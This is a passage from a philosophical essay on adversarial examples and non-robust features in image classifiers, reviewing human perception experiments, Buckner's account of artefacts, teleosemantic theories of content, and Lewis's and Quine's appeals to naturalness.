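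The remaining experiment, with 389 people, is the most convincing. The two versions of each picture were altered towards different classes, and the researchers varied which class they asked about. For example, people might see two versions of an omelette picture and have to choose the one more like a cat. Their answers for the same pair changed with the class named, and they again chose the version altered towards that class about 56% of the time. A general preference for sharper or less distorted pictures would not produce this result.

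The effect is real but small. At a cap of 2, people in this last experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had played no part in making the pictures. When people were asked to name what a single picture showed, they made few mistakes even at a cap of 16.

The attacks were built to fool several networks at once, so they probably altered patterns that many networks share. The results provide little evidence about patterns that only one network uses. People may also have been swayed partly by faint but ordinary shapes. They preferred perturbations made with self-attention networks (the family that includes vision transformers) to those made with convolutional networks, and the self-attention perturbations contained more edges.

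A change that is hard to see can have a large effect inside the visual system. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a network fitted to recordings from monkeys' visual cortex to design nearly invisible changes to pictures. At one recording site, ordinary pictures had produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second, while the altered ones produced 514 on average. The experiment measured neural activity, not what the monkeys took the pictures to show.

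### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given a picture. They ran eight experiments, seven with 200 people and one with 400. People did better than chance in all eight, and readers have taken this as evidence that people can perceive what networks respond to.

Most of the pictures were visible patterns, not slight perturbations. Four of the experiments used computer-made designs that a network confidently labelled as objects, such as a round golden blob labelled "bagel". Another used coloured static. The rest used digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with strange textures. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the panda.

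The original analysis mostly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine.

| Pictures and choices | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
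| Designs, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Designs, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Designs, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

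With 48 labels to choose from, a person who matched the machine on two of the 48 designs counted as agreeing with it. By that method, about 45% of people guessing at random would also have counted as agreeing. None of the 335 people in those two experiments matched the machine on as many as half the designs. Still, 10% agreement is nearly five times chance, so people were picking up something in the designs.

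Dujmović and colleagues thought people who agreed with the network were making educated guesses from colour and rough shape. To test this, they asked 200 people to choose among four labels for each of ten designs. Agreement with the network was 49.8% when the wrong labels were random (chance is 25%). It fell to 28.5% when the researchers chose wrong labels for objects that shared visible features with the design. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" could equally suggest a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. The network had been over 99% confident when choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

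Their other experiments show that the results depend heavily on the choice of pictures. With 200 more people, they replaced the designs with others for the same ten classes, and agreement fell from well above chance to below it. Another 198 people scored 26% on designs made to fool ImageNet networks, where chance was 10%, but stayed close to chance on designs made to fool digit classifiers. When the researchers generated their own static images with a standard attack, people did no better than chance on any of them. In a last experiment with 200 people, designs that nearly all of ten networks labelled alike still drew little agreement from people who had competing labels to choose from.

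Hand-picking tempting wrong labels was bound to lower agreement, but the result still shows that the visible cues fitted several classes about equally well for people and only one for the network. Reznik and colleagues made pictures designed to make pairs of robust networks disagree. On those pictures, the networks matched people no better than chance, even where all ten viewers agreed on the class. A figure for agreement between people and networks therefore means little unless readers know how the researchers picked the pictures.

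### Would people use the features?

None of these studies taught people a non-robust pattern and then tested whether they used it. Dujmović and colleagues argue that networks often rely on features "that humans can see but ignore", and point to attacks that work by changing an object's colour or pose. Those attacks are good evidence about colour and pose, but they don't show what people would do with the faint patterns in a relabelled dataset if they could see them.

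People might well learn to use non-robust features. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static, people improved over just eight trials. To test this directly, researchers could magnify the perturbations from a relabelled dataset, let people practise with the correct labels, and then check whether the patterns helped them classify ambiguous photographs.

Even if people succeeded in using a non-robust pattern to recognize birds, they might treat it as evidence that something is a bird and not as part of what being a bird consists in. Redgrave and Czajka mention hummingbird feeders, which are visible and predict the label "hummingbird" but have no bearing on what species the bird is. A birdwatcher would take the feeder as a clue, then disregard it on seeing that the bird was a sparrow.

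### Looking like a thing and being one

Zhou and Firestone's explanation centres on a related distinction, between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and people have separate concepts for the two. A classifier has to return the best label on its list whatever it is shown, so it can't answer that a golden blob looks like a bagel but isn't one. Buckner adds that nobody built this distinction into the networks or trained them to draw it.

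The results for the computer-made designs fit this fairly well. People agreed with the machine almost equally often whether they had to guess its label or say what the picture was, as one would expect if a forced choice makes people report resemblance too. On this account, the alternative to the network tracking birds is that it tracks things that look like birds, and people perceive that resemblance perfectly well.

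But the proposal can't be a complete explanation, because networks and people also disagree about resemblance. In the two experiments with 48 labels, the machine's label came ninth or tenth on average in people's order of preference. The perturbed panda doesn't look like a gibbon to anyone. At best, the results with slight perturbations suggest a resemblance so faint that it can be detected only by combining the responses of hundreds of people.

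Adding "none of these" to the list of labels wouldn't teach the network the difference between looking like something and being it, because the network would learn the new class from how its examples look. People know that a rubber duck isn't a duck because they know things about ducks that no single picture contains. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* reports a similar difference in a simpler task, picking the odd one out of three objects. People's choices depended more than the network's on what the objects were, as opposed to how they looked.

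### Kind or weight

People and networks seem to differ mostly in how much weight they give to the patterns that many networks share. People lean the same way as networks, towards the class the attack targeted, but far less (52% against 85.3%). The gap is wider than it looks from these percentages. If each chooser compares two impressions that vary with normally distributed noise, the difference between the two pictures, relative to the noise, is about 20 times as large for the network as for people.

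People's responses also depend more on what a change alters than on its size. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to pick one of nine animal classes. Each altered photograph was at most a total distance of 30 from the original, or about 20 steps per colour value if spread evenly. Perturbations from a standard network hardly affected people's answers. Perturbations from a robust network, under the same limit, changed about 90% of answers and could steer people to a chosen class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Some of these changes may have painted in a new animal, in which case people weren't mistaken. But the results show that ordinary attacks hardly affect people because people give little weight to the patterns those attacks alter, not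 because they ignore all changes of that size.

The comparison may make people look more robust than they are, since nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. Every attack on people so far has been transferred from a network, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people could have weaknesses of their own that nobody has found. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) takes a step towards looking for them by tuning networks to individual people's answers and then making pictures meant to steer those answers.

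So the premise that people cannot perceive non-robust features is too strong. People respond to at least some of them, which matters for Quine's idea that evolution shaped our sense of similarity. People may not respond to others at all, and networks can be confident about pictures in which people find nothing, as with the static that left everyone at chance. The clearer difference in kind between people and networks is that people can notice a resemblance and decide that it has no bearing on what the thing is.

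## Real property or artefact of processing

Non-robust features predict the labels of photographs that no network trained on, so they aren't just noise. They could be signal, meaning real properties of the things photographed, or they could be artefacts, meaning patterns that the method of processing helps to produce but that are still useful for prediction. Buckner argues that many discussions of adversarial examples overlook the possibility of artefacts.

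### Patterns that processing helps to produce

One of Buckner's examples comes from signal processing, where engineers approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Suppose a signal jumps back and forth between −1 and 1. The sum of the first five waves overshoots, peaking at 1.18 a twentieth of a cycle after each upward jump. The sum of the first hundred still peaks at 1.18, but only a four-hundredth of a cycle after the jump. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, is a good guide to where the signal jumps but is misleading about its height, which never exceeds 1.

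Lens flare is similar. The streaks in a photograph taken towards a lamp help show the lamp's position and brightness, but their appearance depends as much on the lens as on the lamp. Buckner also describes cycling through a German forest where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had no auras anywhere else in Germany, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, though nobody would call the aura a feature of the forest.

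A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Most people have three types of colour receptor, but many animals, including many birds, have four. Plumage that looks dull to a person may look vivid to a bird, and Buckner counts the extra colours as real features of the plumage.

Buckner concludes that what counts as an artefact depends on the observer and the purpose. The colours a bird sees depend partly on its visual system, so we can't dismiss every pattern that depends on an observer's processing. Purpose matters because information scientists often define artefacts as unwanted effects of processing. Buckner doesn't count the lens flares in J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film as artefacts, because Abrams wanted them, though a viewer who took one for a phaser beam would be making a mistake.

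Where a pattern comes from is a separate question from whether anyone wants it. A lens produces a flare in the same way whatever Abrams intends. The origin matters more for what a classifier tracks, because a network can respond to a trace of the camera whether or not anyone wants it to.

### Tracing a feature to its cause

Buckner proposes three ways to identify artefacts. The first is to find out which design choices produce a feature. For example, networks that generate pictures used to leave faint checkerboard patterns in them. Researchers traced the patterns to the step size of an operation that moves across the picture, and changed the operation to reduce them.

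Buckner would begin with Goh's two kinds of non-robust features. He would keep ensembles but discard containments, since a better feature can always replace a containment. He mistakenly describes ensembles as robust; Goh's ensembles are useful but fragile.

Nakkiran found why his network was vulnerable on the black and white squares, but the weakness doesn't help predict a square's true colour. It is therefore a bug, not an artefact in Buckner's sense.

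Predictive features are harder to judge. Li and colleagues found that the training method strongly affects which of these features a network uses, but a design choice can determine whether a network detects a pattern that exists either way. A bird that lost its fourth type of receptor would stop seeing some of the colours in plumage, but the plumage would stay the same.

Anyone can measure whether a function of the pixels correlates with the labels in photographs that no classifier has processed. The second networks' success on new photographs is indirect evidence that such correlations exist. So the classifiers didn't create them, although earlier processing might have. Compression probably leaves different traces in fur than in open sky, and those traces could predict "dog" much as lens flare predicts a lamp. Results on CIFAR-10.1 can't rule this out because its pictures, though collected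 separately, come from the same Tiny Images dataset as CIFAR-10's.

### Agreement between independent methods

Sociologists often have no single method they fully trust, so they study a question in several ways and have more confidence in an answer that recurs. Buckner suggests doing the same with networks of different kinds. Some non-robust features do well on this test. Networks of five designs learned from the same relabelled set, and when an attack fools many networks, people also lean slightly towards the class it targets. Human vision is a fairly independent check, so at least some of these patterns are unlikely to be artefacts of one network design.

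Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they could share a source of error. The five designs could, because they all learned from the same pictures. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Supervised networks learned little from the features of contrastive networks, but they may have missed a real property, just as animals with three types of colour receptor would fail to confirm what a bird sees with four. Buckner also acknowledges that researchers who don't know which design choices produce a feature won't know what to vary.

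### Acting on the feature

Buckner's remaining test is whether changing the feature changes anything else. Medication that stopped his migraine aura would not have changed the forest. But changing the colour of a surface can change how much heat it absorbs, which matters in climate models.

Researchers can't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones by altering only the photograph. A perturbation that changes the network's label leaves the bird unchanged, but so would painting out the wings. Researchers would need to change the scene or how they record it, for example by photographing the same birds with two cameras or scanning the same slide of colon tissue on two machines. A feature that changed with the equipment would come at least partly from it. None of the experiments on non-robust features described earlier varied the scene or the recording in this way, so it remains unclear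 how much of the predictive pattern comes from the birds and how much from the recording.

A property can fail the test and still be real. Dyeing a sparrow blue wouldn't change its species or its song, but the colour of its feathers is real. Buckner accepts that some sciences may not need features they can manipulate, as long as the pattern holds across many situations.

### The case of protein folding

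Buckner asks whether science should rely on predictive features that people can't understand. His example is protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids settles into a particular shape. In its first competition, DeepMind's network AlphaFold beat the best analytical models at predicting these shapes. Buckner supposes, only for the sake of argument, that such networks detect "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread across the chain, and that these resemble non-robust features.

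The comparison has little support. The work on fingerprints that Buckner cites, by Pablo Gainza and co-authors, is about how the surfaces of already folded proteins interact with other molecules. AlphaFold also uses a pattern that biologists already understood. Two positions in a chain that tend to mutate together across related proteins are often in contact in the folded shape.

Later work bears on the speculation only indirectly. In 2021 Sumit Kumar Jha and co-authors found that small changes to some protein sequences made RoseTTAFold, a similar network, predict radically different shapes. This shows that structure predictors can be fragile too, but Buckner's comparison also requires that the fragile features be the ones that make the predictions accurate.

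In 2023 Gainza and others used surface fingerprints to design new proteins, some of which bound to their intended targets in laboratory tests. Buckner would count such a successful intervention as strong evidence that the fingerprints are not mere artefacts. But the result concerns binding and provides little evidence about how networks predict folding.

### What a state carries information about

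If the faint patterns turned out to be as much a part of birds as wings are, a network could be tracking either of two real properties, and something would have to determine which one it tracks. Philosophers of mind have a similar problem in explaining what thoughts and perceptions are about. One answer is that a state is about whatever it carries information about.

Fred Dretske gave a strict definition of carrying information in 1981. In a later version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and has probability 1 given the state and suitable background circumstances. This rules out mistakes, because a state can't indicate something that isn't so. Jerry Fodor called a related difficulty the disjunction problem. If a state is about whatever causes it, the brain area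 described earlier, which responds to faces and to outlets that look like them, represents "a face or an outlet", and neither response is a mistake.

The same problem arises with the two-measurement classifier, which outputs the sign of x1 + 40·x2, where x1 represents what people see and x2 the faint pattern. Under the strict definition, the output indicates the sign of that sum, and no attack can make that indication wrong.

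A looser definition, which requires only high probability instead of certainty, allows too many candidates. The output matches the true label 98.7% of the time and the sign of x2 98.3% of the time. If x1 were twice as variable, the best classifier would match the label 98.0% of the time and the sign of x2 99.0% of the time. It seems unlikely that such a small difference could determine whether the classifier tracks birds or the faint pattern.

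In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that Dretske faces a dilemma. If a state must correlate perfectly with what it represents, its content is determinate, but there is no realistic room for error during learning. If imperfect correlation is enough, error is possible, but the same state then correlates to some degree with flies, prey and small dark specks, so correlation doesn't settle which of them it represents.

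### Flies or small dark moving things

Dretske later added history to his theory. In the revised version, a state represents what selection or learning has given it the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. Dretske tested the idea on the example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which leads them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them.

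Using a bar magnet to redirect the bacteria closely resembles an adversarial attack, because it changes the cue but not the location of the sediment. The bacteria's internal magnets have misled them if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought selection alone could not determine which description of their function is correct.

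The best-known version of the dispute is about frogs, which snap at any small dark moving thing. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues put a metal dome around a frog's eye and used magnets to move objects inside it. *The Foundations of Cognition* describes how they recorded signals from the optic nerve while small dark objects moved into view, much as insects would.

Fodor imagined an environment where every fly is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly. Snapping at either is equally useful there, so he argued that natural selection can't determine which one the frog's eye detects. In *Fodor Against Darwinism*, he adds that even if catching flies is an adaptation, it doesn't follow that selection favoured the behaviour for catching flies. *Darwin and Disjunction* replies that a state counts as the solution to an evolutionary problem only under some descriptions.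 Frogs need food, for example, and "small dark thing" doesn't describe what solves that problem.

Ruth Millikan bases the signal's meaning on the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system evolved because it provided food, which it did only when the signal coincided with food, so on her theory the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander instead bases the meaning on the system that produces the signal. A frog's eye cannot respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. On her theory, the signal means roughly "something small, dark and moving", and the frog makes no perceptual mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

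*How Frogs See the World* proposes judging these theories by how well they fit scientific explanations of animal behaviour, and argues that Millikan's fails. Paul Pietroski illustrates the worry with imaginary animals called kimu, which enjoy seeing red. Every morning they climb a hill towards something red, and so happen to avoid predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in them means that there are no predators around. But if someone planted a red flag among the predators, the kimu would run towards it. Millikan accepts this consequence and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. Other philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, think there may be no single right answer in simple cases like the frog.

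Applying Millikan's theory to a classifier means finding what uses its output. During training, the loss calculation used it, comparing it with a label. The output might then mean "people label this 'bird'" or, if the labels were reliable, "this is a bird". However, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that such theories presuppose a system that already makes organised use of its states. Comparing an output with a label may not count as such use.

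On Neander's theory, the answer depends on where the pattern comes from. She holds that a visual system can represent a distant object if it evolved to respond to light as a means of responding to that object. If plumage causes the faint pattern in a photograph, responding to the pattern is a means of responding to plumage, but a pattern that comes from the sky behind the bird only accompanies the bird. Even if plumage is the cause, her theory would favour visible plumage over being a bird as the property represented, just as it favours being small and dark over being food.

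### What training selects for

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the selectional approach to language models by giving a set of parameters the function of lowering the loss. It notes that mutations are random, whereas each training step changes the parameters in a direction chosen to reduce the loss. But that choice of direction doesn't settle which of two predictive cues the parameters have the function of tracking.

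Fodor's imaginary frog is harder to interpret than a real classifier, because flies and specks always occur together in its environment. In the example with two measurements, x2 alone points to the wrong label about 2% of the time, and in those cases training rewards the network for agreeing with the label rather than with the faint pattern. On the selectional theory, this is some reason to say that training favoured birds, or more precisely whatever the labellers called birds, including any pictures they mislabelled.

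But training also strengthens the network's response to the faint pattern. With a standard loss function and both weights starting at zero, the first step raises x1's weight ten times as much as x2's. By the end of training, x2's weight is 40 times as large as x1's.

Buckner reports a proposal by Mark Rowlands that distinguishes an animal's functions from those of its parts. A cell in the visual cortex may have the function of detecting edges, while the animal has the function of finding food or shelter. Likewise, training may have selected parts of a network for detecting faint patterns and the whole network for classifying birds as people do. Training can therefore select the whole network for tracking the intended property without selecting every part for tracking it.

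Fodor thought that artificial selection avoids his problem because, as *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* recounts, a breeder whose animals have two correlated traits can say which one the selection was for. The people who train a classifier can also say that they wanted it to recognise birds. But a breeder chooses which animals reproduce, whereas trainers choose the pictures, labels and loss, and the training procedure determines which cues the classifier uses.

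That procedure can even weaken the training signal for the intended property. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once a network can use an unreliable cue to fit most examples confidently, those examples contribute little further gradient for learning the intended features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a rule in which two inputs predict the label only in combination. When a simpler, unreliable cue is also present, the network fails to learn the rule from a number of examples that would otherwise be enough.

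The question is easier to answer for the second network in the relabelling experiment because of how it was trained. In the shifted set, every picture labelled "frog" showed a dog, apart from any labelling mistakes in CIFAR-10, so training never rewarded this network for calling a frog a frog. Even though it can correctly label an ordinary photograph of a frog, its own training selected it for detecting the faint pattern, not for detecting frogs. Someone who thinks it tracks the intended property could appeal to the first network, which was trained on pictures of frogs, but would then have to explain how the second network inherited the function of detecting them.

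On this view, two networks could give the same answers and still track different properties because their histories differ. In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, lightning in a swamp accidentally creates an exact replica of Davidson that talks just as he did. Standard selectional theories imply that the replica has no beliefs, because it has no history of selection or learning. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Nicholas Shea accepts this conclusion for a new replica but thinks its states could gain content as it learned from feedback.

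On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a state represents whatever the system would get better at tracking as it learned from its own prediction errors. An ordinary classifier stops learning after training and cannot detect its own errors, so the theory doesn't apply to it directly. If people kept supplying corrections, what the classifier learned to track would depend on the pictures they chose. More ordinary photographs would leave the faint pattern useful, while correctly labelled adversarial pictures would push the classifier towards tracking the visible bird.

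## Whether natural properties can fix what was meant

If a classifier's history doesn't settle whether it tracks birds or a faint pattern that accompanies them, perhaps the nature of the two properties does. The naturalness reply applies this idea to words. According to the reply, when a speaker's examples fit several rules, she means the most natural one. Philosophers have used it to explain both what a speaker means and what a learner will pick up. Networks that rely on non-robust features seem to be a counterexample, because they trained on our examples and came to rely partly on properties nobody had in mind, but this evidence bears very differently on the two explanations.

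### Two versions of the reply

Kripke's problem, in a passage that Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quotes, was that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples" of addition. The meaning version of the reply is about what makes it true that he meant addition anyway:

1. Everything a speaker has said and done with a word fits several rules.
2. Some of these rules are more natural than others.
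3. When several rules fit equally well, the speaker means the most natural one, because its being the most natural is part of what makes it the rule she means.
4. Addition is more natural than quus.
5. So a speaker whose use of "plus" fits both means addition.

The learning version is about which rule someone will acquire from examples:

1. A learner's examples fit several rules.
2. Some of these rules are more natural than others.
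3. Learners acquire the most natural rule that fits their examples.
4. The rule the teacher intends is the most natural one that fits.
5. So learners acquire the rule the teacher intends.

Step 3 of the meaning version is a claim about what meaning consists in, and it could be true even if every pupil misunderstood the speaker. Experiments can refute step 3 of the learning version, because it is a prediction.

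### Addition by default

David Lewis argued for the meaning version in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where he defends what he calls the naive answer to Kripke. According to this answer, someone who means quus intends to do something different once the numbers get big. An ordinary speaker has no such intention, so she means addition. Lewis thinks this is right, provided that a theory of properties can support the judgement that cases of adding are all alike in a way that cases of quadding are not.

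People can still mean quus if they do so deliberately. Lewis imagines someone who decides to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow. She has thought something that fits quus better than addition, and this outweighs addition's greater naturalness. Kripke's sceptic found no positive fact in favour of addition, but Lewis replies that none is needed, because "Addition can win by default".

He developed the idea further in response to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any consistent theory is true under some way of matching words to things. A simple version of Putnam's argument pairs every object with another object. Each name is then reinterpreted to stand for its bearer's partner, and each adjective to apply to the partners of the things it used to apply to. Every simple sentence that was true stays true, even though "that puffin" may now refer to something that isn't a puffin.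 The way people use whole sentences can't rule out these shuffled meanings, but they are less natural than the ordinary ones.

Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, ranks the silver things as a more natural class than the metal things, followed by the green things and then the grue things, all far above a random collection. "Grue" still means grue, because its definition leaves little choice. The correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between natural meanings and fit with what people say. Lewis admits that this trade-off is vague and accepts that some words will therefore have somewhat indeterminate meanings.

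For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of basic physics, such as mass and charge. Cats, pencils and puddles are less natural because only long chains of definitions connect them with basic physics, but random collections would need far longer chains. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, measures a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties, those of basic physics. One simple way to measure length is to count connectives. "Has positive charge and unit mass" contains one connective, "and", so it scores 1. Higher scores mean less natural properties.

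The idea gives attractive results in some real cases. Before the twentieth century, physicists' use of "mass" fitted both rest mass and a quantity that also includes kinetic energy. Physicists now use the word for rest mass, which doesn't depend on how fast the observer is moving. If rest mass is also the more natural quantity, we can say Newton was talking about it all along.

### Whether Lewis held this view

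In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson says that on the orthodox reading of Lewis, a word means the most natural property more or less consistent with its use. Wolfgang Schwarz rejects that reading. Lewis had argued since 1969 that conventions give sentences their meanings, and that these conventions consist of speakers' beliefs and expectations about one another. Schwarz argues that these beliefs and expectations already fix the interpretation of the language, to the extent that anything does, so there is no need to add naturalness separately. Other readers of Lewis see no tension between explaining meaning by convention and giving naturalness a role.

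Weatherson takes a position in between. On his reading, naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable. Interpreters should credit people with reasonable beliefs where they can, and people's beliefs determine what their words mean. Judging what a word means by naturalness as well as use is then a helpful rule of thumb, which gives the right result for "green" and "grue" but can fail in stranger cases.

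Williams finds more continuity in Lewis's thought. In 1975 Lewis held that the right account of a language's words is the best one that yields the right meanings for whole sentences, and he worried that "best" reflected only our ways of judging. Simplicity is an especially difficult standard to apply, because anyone can shorten a complicated theory to one short sentence by inventing a predicate that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it isn't. Requiring theorists to define their terms from perfectly natural properties prevents this. So in Williams's view, Lewis's later appeal to naturalness was a better way of measuring the simplicity he had always cared about. The earlier *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2005) had argued that the proposal was not ad hoc but had severe limitations.

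The dispute matters here because Weatherson also distinguishes two kinds of naturalness. Some properties are basic to the laws of nature, and others are reasonable to project, meaning that one can reasonably generalise from examined cases to new ones. Green is easy to project, although it is not central to the laws of nature. Being an electron is basic to physics, but Weatherson doubts that it is reasonable to project unless one already knows how natural it is. He thinks that only being reasonable to project matters to meaning. As Drobňák (2017) points out, that gives fundamental properties a smaller role than they have on the standard reading. On Weatherson's view, whether non-robust features are a reasonable basis for prediction is therefore relevant to meaning.

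### Kripke's objection to simplicity

Kripke had already considered whether the simplicity of the addition hypothesis could answer the sceptic. He objected that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses but can't make one of them true. If all six lights in a house go out, one blown fuse is a simpler explanation than six bulbs failing together, and probably the right one. But the simplicity of that explanation doesn't determine whether the fuse has blown. Likewise, if nothing about a speaker makes it true that she meant addition, the simplicity of that hypothesis can't make it true.

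The set-up of the problem strengthens the objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sceptic grants the speaker perfect access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that could matter, so she does not need rules for guessing at hidden facts.

The objection defeats any appeal to naturalness as evidence, but Lewis treats naturalness as part of what gives a thought its content. He warns against treating the claim that people mostly think about natural properties as a discovery about human psychology. He compares his view with his account of laws of nature, on which a law is a regularity that belongs to the system that best combines simplicity with information about the world. On that account, simplicity is part of what makes a regularity a law, not just evidence that it is one.

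It is less clear that Lewis gives the sceptic what he asked for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sceptic wants facts about the speaker that show both what she meant and why she is justified in answering 125. Lewis's answer depends partly on something outside the speaker, the difference between addition and quus. He can fairly appeal to this, since a relation between a person and a function may depend on both. Justification is harder to explain, because a speaker who means addition by default, and who has never heard of natural properties, has no reason to give when someone asks why she said 125. Lewis's theory implies that her answer is correct, but not that anything she is aware of guided her to it.

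The sceptic could also ask what Lewis means by "natural", since past uses of that word fit deviant rules too. Lewis answers a similar challenge from Putnam by saying that interpretations have to conform to the constraint itself, which doesn't depend on anyone stating it. The sceptic can keep the argument going by questioning every word of every answer, but doing so doesn't show that he is right.

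### Quine's appeal to evolution

Quine's use of naturalness supports the learning version. In a 1969 passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes a sense of similarity as part of our animal endowment. He says natural selection presumably produced it, so far as it fits regularities in nature and gives us simple expectations that come true. Goodman had concluded that green's only advantage over grue was that people had long used it in predictions, which might be a historical accident. Quine's explanation for this long use was that noticing green things helped our ancestors survive.

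This makes the learning version plausible for human pupils and teachers. A child who sees a few ducks and hears the word "duck" will probably group them much as the teacher does, because both inherited the same sense of similarity. The rule that seems most natural to the child is then also the one the teacher intends, even if it doesn't match any deep division in the world.

Quine did not think people should rely on their inherited sense of similarity forever. It changes as we grow up, and scientists eventually replace it with standards taken from their theories. Whales look like fish, for example, but biologists have good reasons to group them with mammals.

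### A learner with a different starting point

Buckner argues that adversarial examples show another route to successful prediction that Quine might have considered. Our evolved sense of similarity has led to successful predictions, which gives us some reason to trust it. But a neural network, which didn't inherit that sense, found non-robust features that also predict well, so success at prediction doesn't single out the properties that people find natural. Quine hadn't claimed that it did, and Buckner reads him as giving only a practical reason to start from our own sense of similarity. Buckner adds that a pragmatist like Quine should welcome other features if they improved prediction and control.

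If people can never grasp non-robust features, explanations that use them may never give anyone a feeling of understanding. Buckner replies that explanations have other virtues, such as precision, accuracy and agreement with background theory, which could make up for this loss.

An adversarial attack is defined as one that changes the network's classification but not a person's, and he infers from this that non-robust features are unnatural in Quine's sense. The inference is too quick, because people in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues leaned slightly towards the class an attack had targeted. Our sense of similarity therefore seems to give at least some of these features a very small weight.

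A more serious limit on the challenge is that people chose the labels by looking at the pictures. A classifier that does well has predicted what people call things, so its non-robust features are rival signs of the same human categories. Similarly, a trained dog and a customs officer with an X-ray machine may both find the suitcases that contain cheese. They use different signs, but that doesn't mean they disagree about which suitcases belong together.

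Contrastive networks provide a better test because they learn without labels. Li and colleagues found that these networks also have fragile features that carry a lot of information about the classes. But their training still draws on human judgement, because the trainers decided that a cropped or recoloured picture counts as similar to the original.

Buckner's challenge therefore succeeds against the idea that good prediction requires our sense of similarity, but it is much weaker against the idea that this sense determines which categories we want to predict.

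### Rivals without an arbitrary switch

Philosophers designed the naturalness reply to rule out properties such as grue, and it does this well. It also rules out the artificial twin of a robust feature. The twin reverses whenever a colour value isn't a whole number, so, like quus, it is "worse by a disjunction".

Weatherson argues that every learner must rule out most properties of this kind. "Gred" and "grurple" are defined like "grue", but with red and purple in place of blue for unexamined emeralds. All the emeralds examined so far are green, grue, gred and grurple. If they supported all four generalisations equally, we would have as much reason to expect the next emerald to be blue, red or purple as green, and nobody could learn anything from experience. So every learner has to favour some properties over others, but the argument doesn't imply that all learners favour the same ones.

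The non-robust features that networks use probably don't switch rules at an arbitrary point, as quus does. In the example with two measurements, the faint measurement x2 is as easy to state as the visible measurement x1. On real photographs, the likely rival to "bird" is a weighted sum of many weak cues. Its definition is long, but it treats every picture the same way, so Lewis's complaint about quus doesn't apply to it.

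This is a serious problem for the learning version, which needs "natural" to have the same sense in steps 3 and 4. If "natural" means easy for a particular machine to learn, step 3 is nearly true by definition, but step 4 is false of image classifiers, because they learn a rule that relies partly on patterns the labellers did not intend. If "natural" means salient to people, step 4 may well be true, but step 3 is false of the same classifiers, because they give far more weight than people do to patterns that people barely notice.

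The argument still fails if "natural" is understood in Lewis's sense. Training rewards a network for agreeing with labels, and nothing in the procedure favours deep divisions in the world over shallow ones. Some non-robust features might even mark deep divisions that people don't notice. A theorem by He and Wu about learners with few internal states does guarantee that some machines acquire the intended rule, but only because their design suits it.

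The failure is only partial, because networks also use robust features. A weaker form of the learning version is therefore still tenable, namely that examples from people usually lead a network to rely on some of the properties people have in mind.

### A sum of pixel values or a frog

Measuring naturalness by length of definition has the awkward consequence that a linear classifier's rule for labelling photographs "frog" is probably more natural than the property of being a frog. The rule takes 3,072 multiplications to weight a picture's colour values, 3,071 additions to sum the results and one comparison with a threshold, or 6,144 steps. Nobody knows how to define a frog in terms of mass and charge, and Williams writes that he has no idea what such a definition would look like even for shoes and string. But a definition that covered a frog's anatomy or ancestry would surely take more than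 6,144 steps. A deep network's rule is much longer than the linear one, though it too might be shorter than a definition of "frog".

A defender of Lewis could object that colour values are far from basic. They are numbers that a camera and a file format assign to light, so a full definition would have to describe both, which makes the sum less natural than it first seems. But the "frog" label in CIFAR-10 applies to photographs of frogs, and a definition of those would have to mention cameras as well as frogs.

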